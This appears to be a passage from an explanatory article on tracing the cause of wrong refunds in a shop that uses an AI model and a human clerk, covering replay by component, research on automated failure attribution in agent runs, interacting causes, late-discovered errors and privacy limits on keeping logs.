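| The clerk pays less attention | The clerk misses more seeds of every kind | Give the missed seeds back with plenty of time, and the clerk finds the errors | Errors that are harder to spot |
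| The screen leaves out evidence | The clerk misses more seeds of one kind | Show the same cases with the missing record | A less attentive clerk |
| The errors are harder to spot | The clerk catches as many of the old kinds of seed, but more real errors escape | Make new seeds from recent escaped errors | A less attentive clerk |

A manager is likely to blame the clerk too often, because the clerk approved every escaped error that reached the desk. An easy check is to give the clerk the missed cases again with no time limit. If the clerk now finds the errors, the problem is the queue or the clerk's attention. If not, more time won't help, and the shop should look at the screen or the clerk's training.

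Causes also trigger each other. For example, a model update that introduces unfamiliar errors raises e and lowers h at once. A jump in e can produce so many rejections and queries that the queue backs up and more records go stale while they wait.

### How well automated diagnosis works

Replay by component finds what changed in the system, but not where a particular run went wrong. Reading the logs by hand to find the mistake is slow when an agent takes dozens of steps per refund. Researchers are therefore building tools for failure attribution, which means identifying the step in a failed run where the decisive mistake occurred.

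The most obvious mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 simulated banking tasks that an agent had failed. In 78 of them, the agent had got a required action wrong or left it out. The first such mistake came a median of four required steps before the failure showed, and up to 26 before. On average, 3.2 further violations followed it. In one task, the agent left the amount out of a cheque deposit, so the deposit failed and the agent could not close the account as the customer had asked. When asked to repair its own run, the agent attributed the failure to the account information and made the same faulty call again.

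One system links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then traces the failure back along those links. It repaired 69% of initially failed tasks across banking, retail and airline work. Retrying without any diagnosis repaired about 43%, so diagnosis added about 26 percentage points.

Scoring a diagnosis requires knowing the true cause, and the surest way to know it is to plant the fault. Pothuru and colleagues, who corrupted one search and let the agent carry on, also altered single facts in documents that otherwise looked relevant. When they did this at the second search, an AI judge that read the log identified the corrupted search in 49% of 51 failed runs. Another method identified it in 59% by repairing one search at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and checking whether the final answer became correct. The difference could easily be chance, and both methods had been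 given the correct final answer, which the refund shop wouldn't have for a new case.

A third method repaired one search and then had the agent redo everything after it. It was right only 14% of the time, even though this approach seems more realistic, probably because it tried the earliest search first. Rerunning from there also replaced the corrupted second search, so the final answer was correct and the method wrongly identified the first search as the faulty one. The shop could make the same mistake by rerunning a refund from the start with one early step corrected. The placebo that Canale and Soulis used, a rerun from the same point with nothing corrected, guards against this because it would succeed too.

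Tools for finding the step that caused a failure do much better on planted errors than on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, fast model to rank the steps of a failed run by how likely each was to be the decisive error. They tested it on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), that dataset was made by planting one error in each of thousands of successful runs and keeping the runs that failed as a result. The model found the right step 88.5% of the time on Who&When Pro, but 27.1% of the time on 218 natural failures from another collection.

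Run length and the amount of training data explain some of that gap. The natural runs averaged 27 steps and the planted ones 6, and there were far fewer natural runs to learn from. But the tool may also have learned what a planted error looks like. It still scored 86.8% on the planted errors when Duan and colleagues masked the words that carried the content, which would be odd if it relied on the content to find the mistake. On runs from kinds of agent software absent from its training data, it was right in 49.0% of runs, while always naming the last step would have been right in 49.4%.

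Simple rules like that are worth trying before buying a diagnostic tool. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step as the cause was right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of failed airline and retail tasks, though many of those runs had only one step. The same rule would do badly on the banking tasks, where the cause usually came well before the end.

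The most widely used natural test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which people marked the decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identified the right step in 47.6% of the runs from automatically assembled teams and 34.5% of those from hand-built teams, without access to the correct answer. Later steps often look worse than the one that caused the failure, so the method adds their signs of trouble to the scores of the earlier steps they depended on.

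These tools are already useful for narrowing down which steps to check first. On the automatically assembled part of Who&When, where runs average about nine steps, the first choice of Duan and colleagues' tool was the decisive step 37.5% of the time, and its top three choices included that step 77.8% of the time. Three steps picked at random would have included it 35% of the time. An engineer can save a good deal of work by reading the top three steps first, then reading the rest if none of the three explains the failure.

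An engineer at the shop could also learn from successful runs, by putting a failed kettle refund next to a similar one that went well and looking for the point where they differ. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, automated this by training a model on 100 successful runs and having it flag steps in failed runs that departed from the usual pattern. Compared with asking a language model, this improved the F1 score, which penalises both missed steps and steps wrongly flagged, by 20% on familiar kinds of data and 7% on unfamiliar ones. This advantage may not hold everywhere. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran the same method on the two parts of Who&When, it identified the right step only 16.7% and 10.1% of the time, well behind the best method that prompted a language model. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because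 Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues were promoting a rival method and required a single step, where the original could flag several.

Another problem is that the tool stops reading long logs too soon. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens, roughly 200,000 words. Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.47 when it gave one diagnosis, and 0.61 after three further prompts to challenge its answer and read evidence it hadn't yet examined. Asking it only to reconsider hardly helped. On short logs, where it had already read nearly everything, the extra prompts often led it to abandon a correct answer.

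A model that explains failures well may be less effective at watching the shop's assistant live. Canale and Soulis tested four models in both roles on the same 62 failed runs. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it was given the full run and told that it had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to intervene during the run. The other three models showed no clear difference between the roles. When intervening live, Sol tended to step in early and have the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

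Simple checks should come before any of these tools. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM, 2026) traced nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to output that the next component couldn't read, for example because a field was missing. A few lines of ordinary code can detect many of these failures. But they usually stop the process visibly, so they probably account for few of the 16 wrong refunds.

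### When the cause stays uncertain

Even with perfect measurements, it isn't always possible to divide an increase in escaped errors between the assistant and the clerk. When both got worse, e doubled from 2% to 4% and h fell from 80% to 60%. Either change alone would have raised escaped errors from 0.4% to 0.8%, but together they raised them to 1.6%. Each accounts for 0.4 points of the increase, and the remaining 0.4 arose only because both happened, so there is no single correct figure for the clerk's share. It is more useful to estimate what each repair would achieve, and here fixing either one would bring the rate down to 0.8%.

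Replay has the same problem with components. A new model may work well with the old prompt, and the old model with the new prompt, while the two new versions fail together. Restoring either old version then removes the errors, so both the model and the prompt appear to be at fault. When two faults can each cause a refund error, such as an outdated policy document and a prompt that misstates the deadline, restoring only one component changes nothing, so neither appears to be at fault. Testing every combination of old and new versions of five components takes 32 replays of the whole set, which software can do overnight if the old versions still run. It's easier to avoid the problem by making one change at a time.

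Recent refunds look more accurate than they were because some mistakes are discovered late. Suppose the shop learns of 20% of its wrong refunds within a week and 60% within two months. If the true number of mistakes stays the same, last week's refunds will show a third as many as those from two months ago. If the true number quadruples, last week's count will be only a third higher than the older one, and the manager may not notice. The manager can correct for this by comparing refunds at the same age, for example by counting only mistakes found within seven days of payment. Random audits avoid most of the delay, because the auditor doesn't wait for a complaint.

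Privacy limits how much of the record the shop can keep. The log needed for replay contains customers' names, addresses, messages and purchases, so a single theft could expose all of them. Anthropic's engineers found in 2025 that rules protecting users' conversations can also slow the search for a fault. The shop could delete full records after 30 days, but then it couldn't replay a mistake that surfaces after 60. It could keep full records only for a random sample and for every refund disputed within the 30 days, which preserves enough cases to compare error rates.

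Replacing names with made-up ones also helps, but it can change the result. For example, the assistant may mishandle a refund for a present because the names on the request and the order differ. If the software gives both the same invented name, the replayed refund goes through correctly and the fault can't be found. The software has to give each real name its own invented name and use it throughout.
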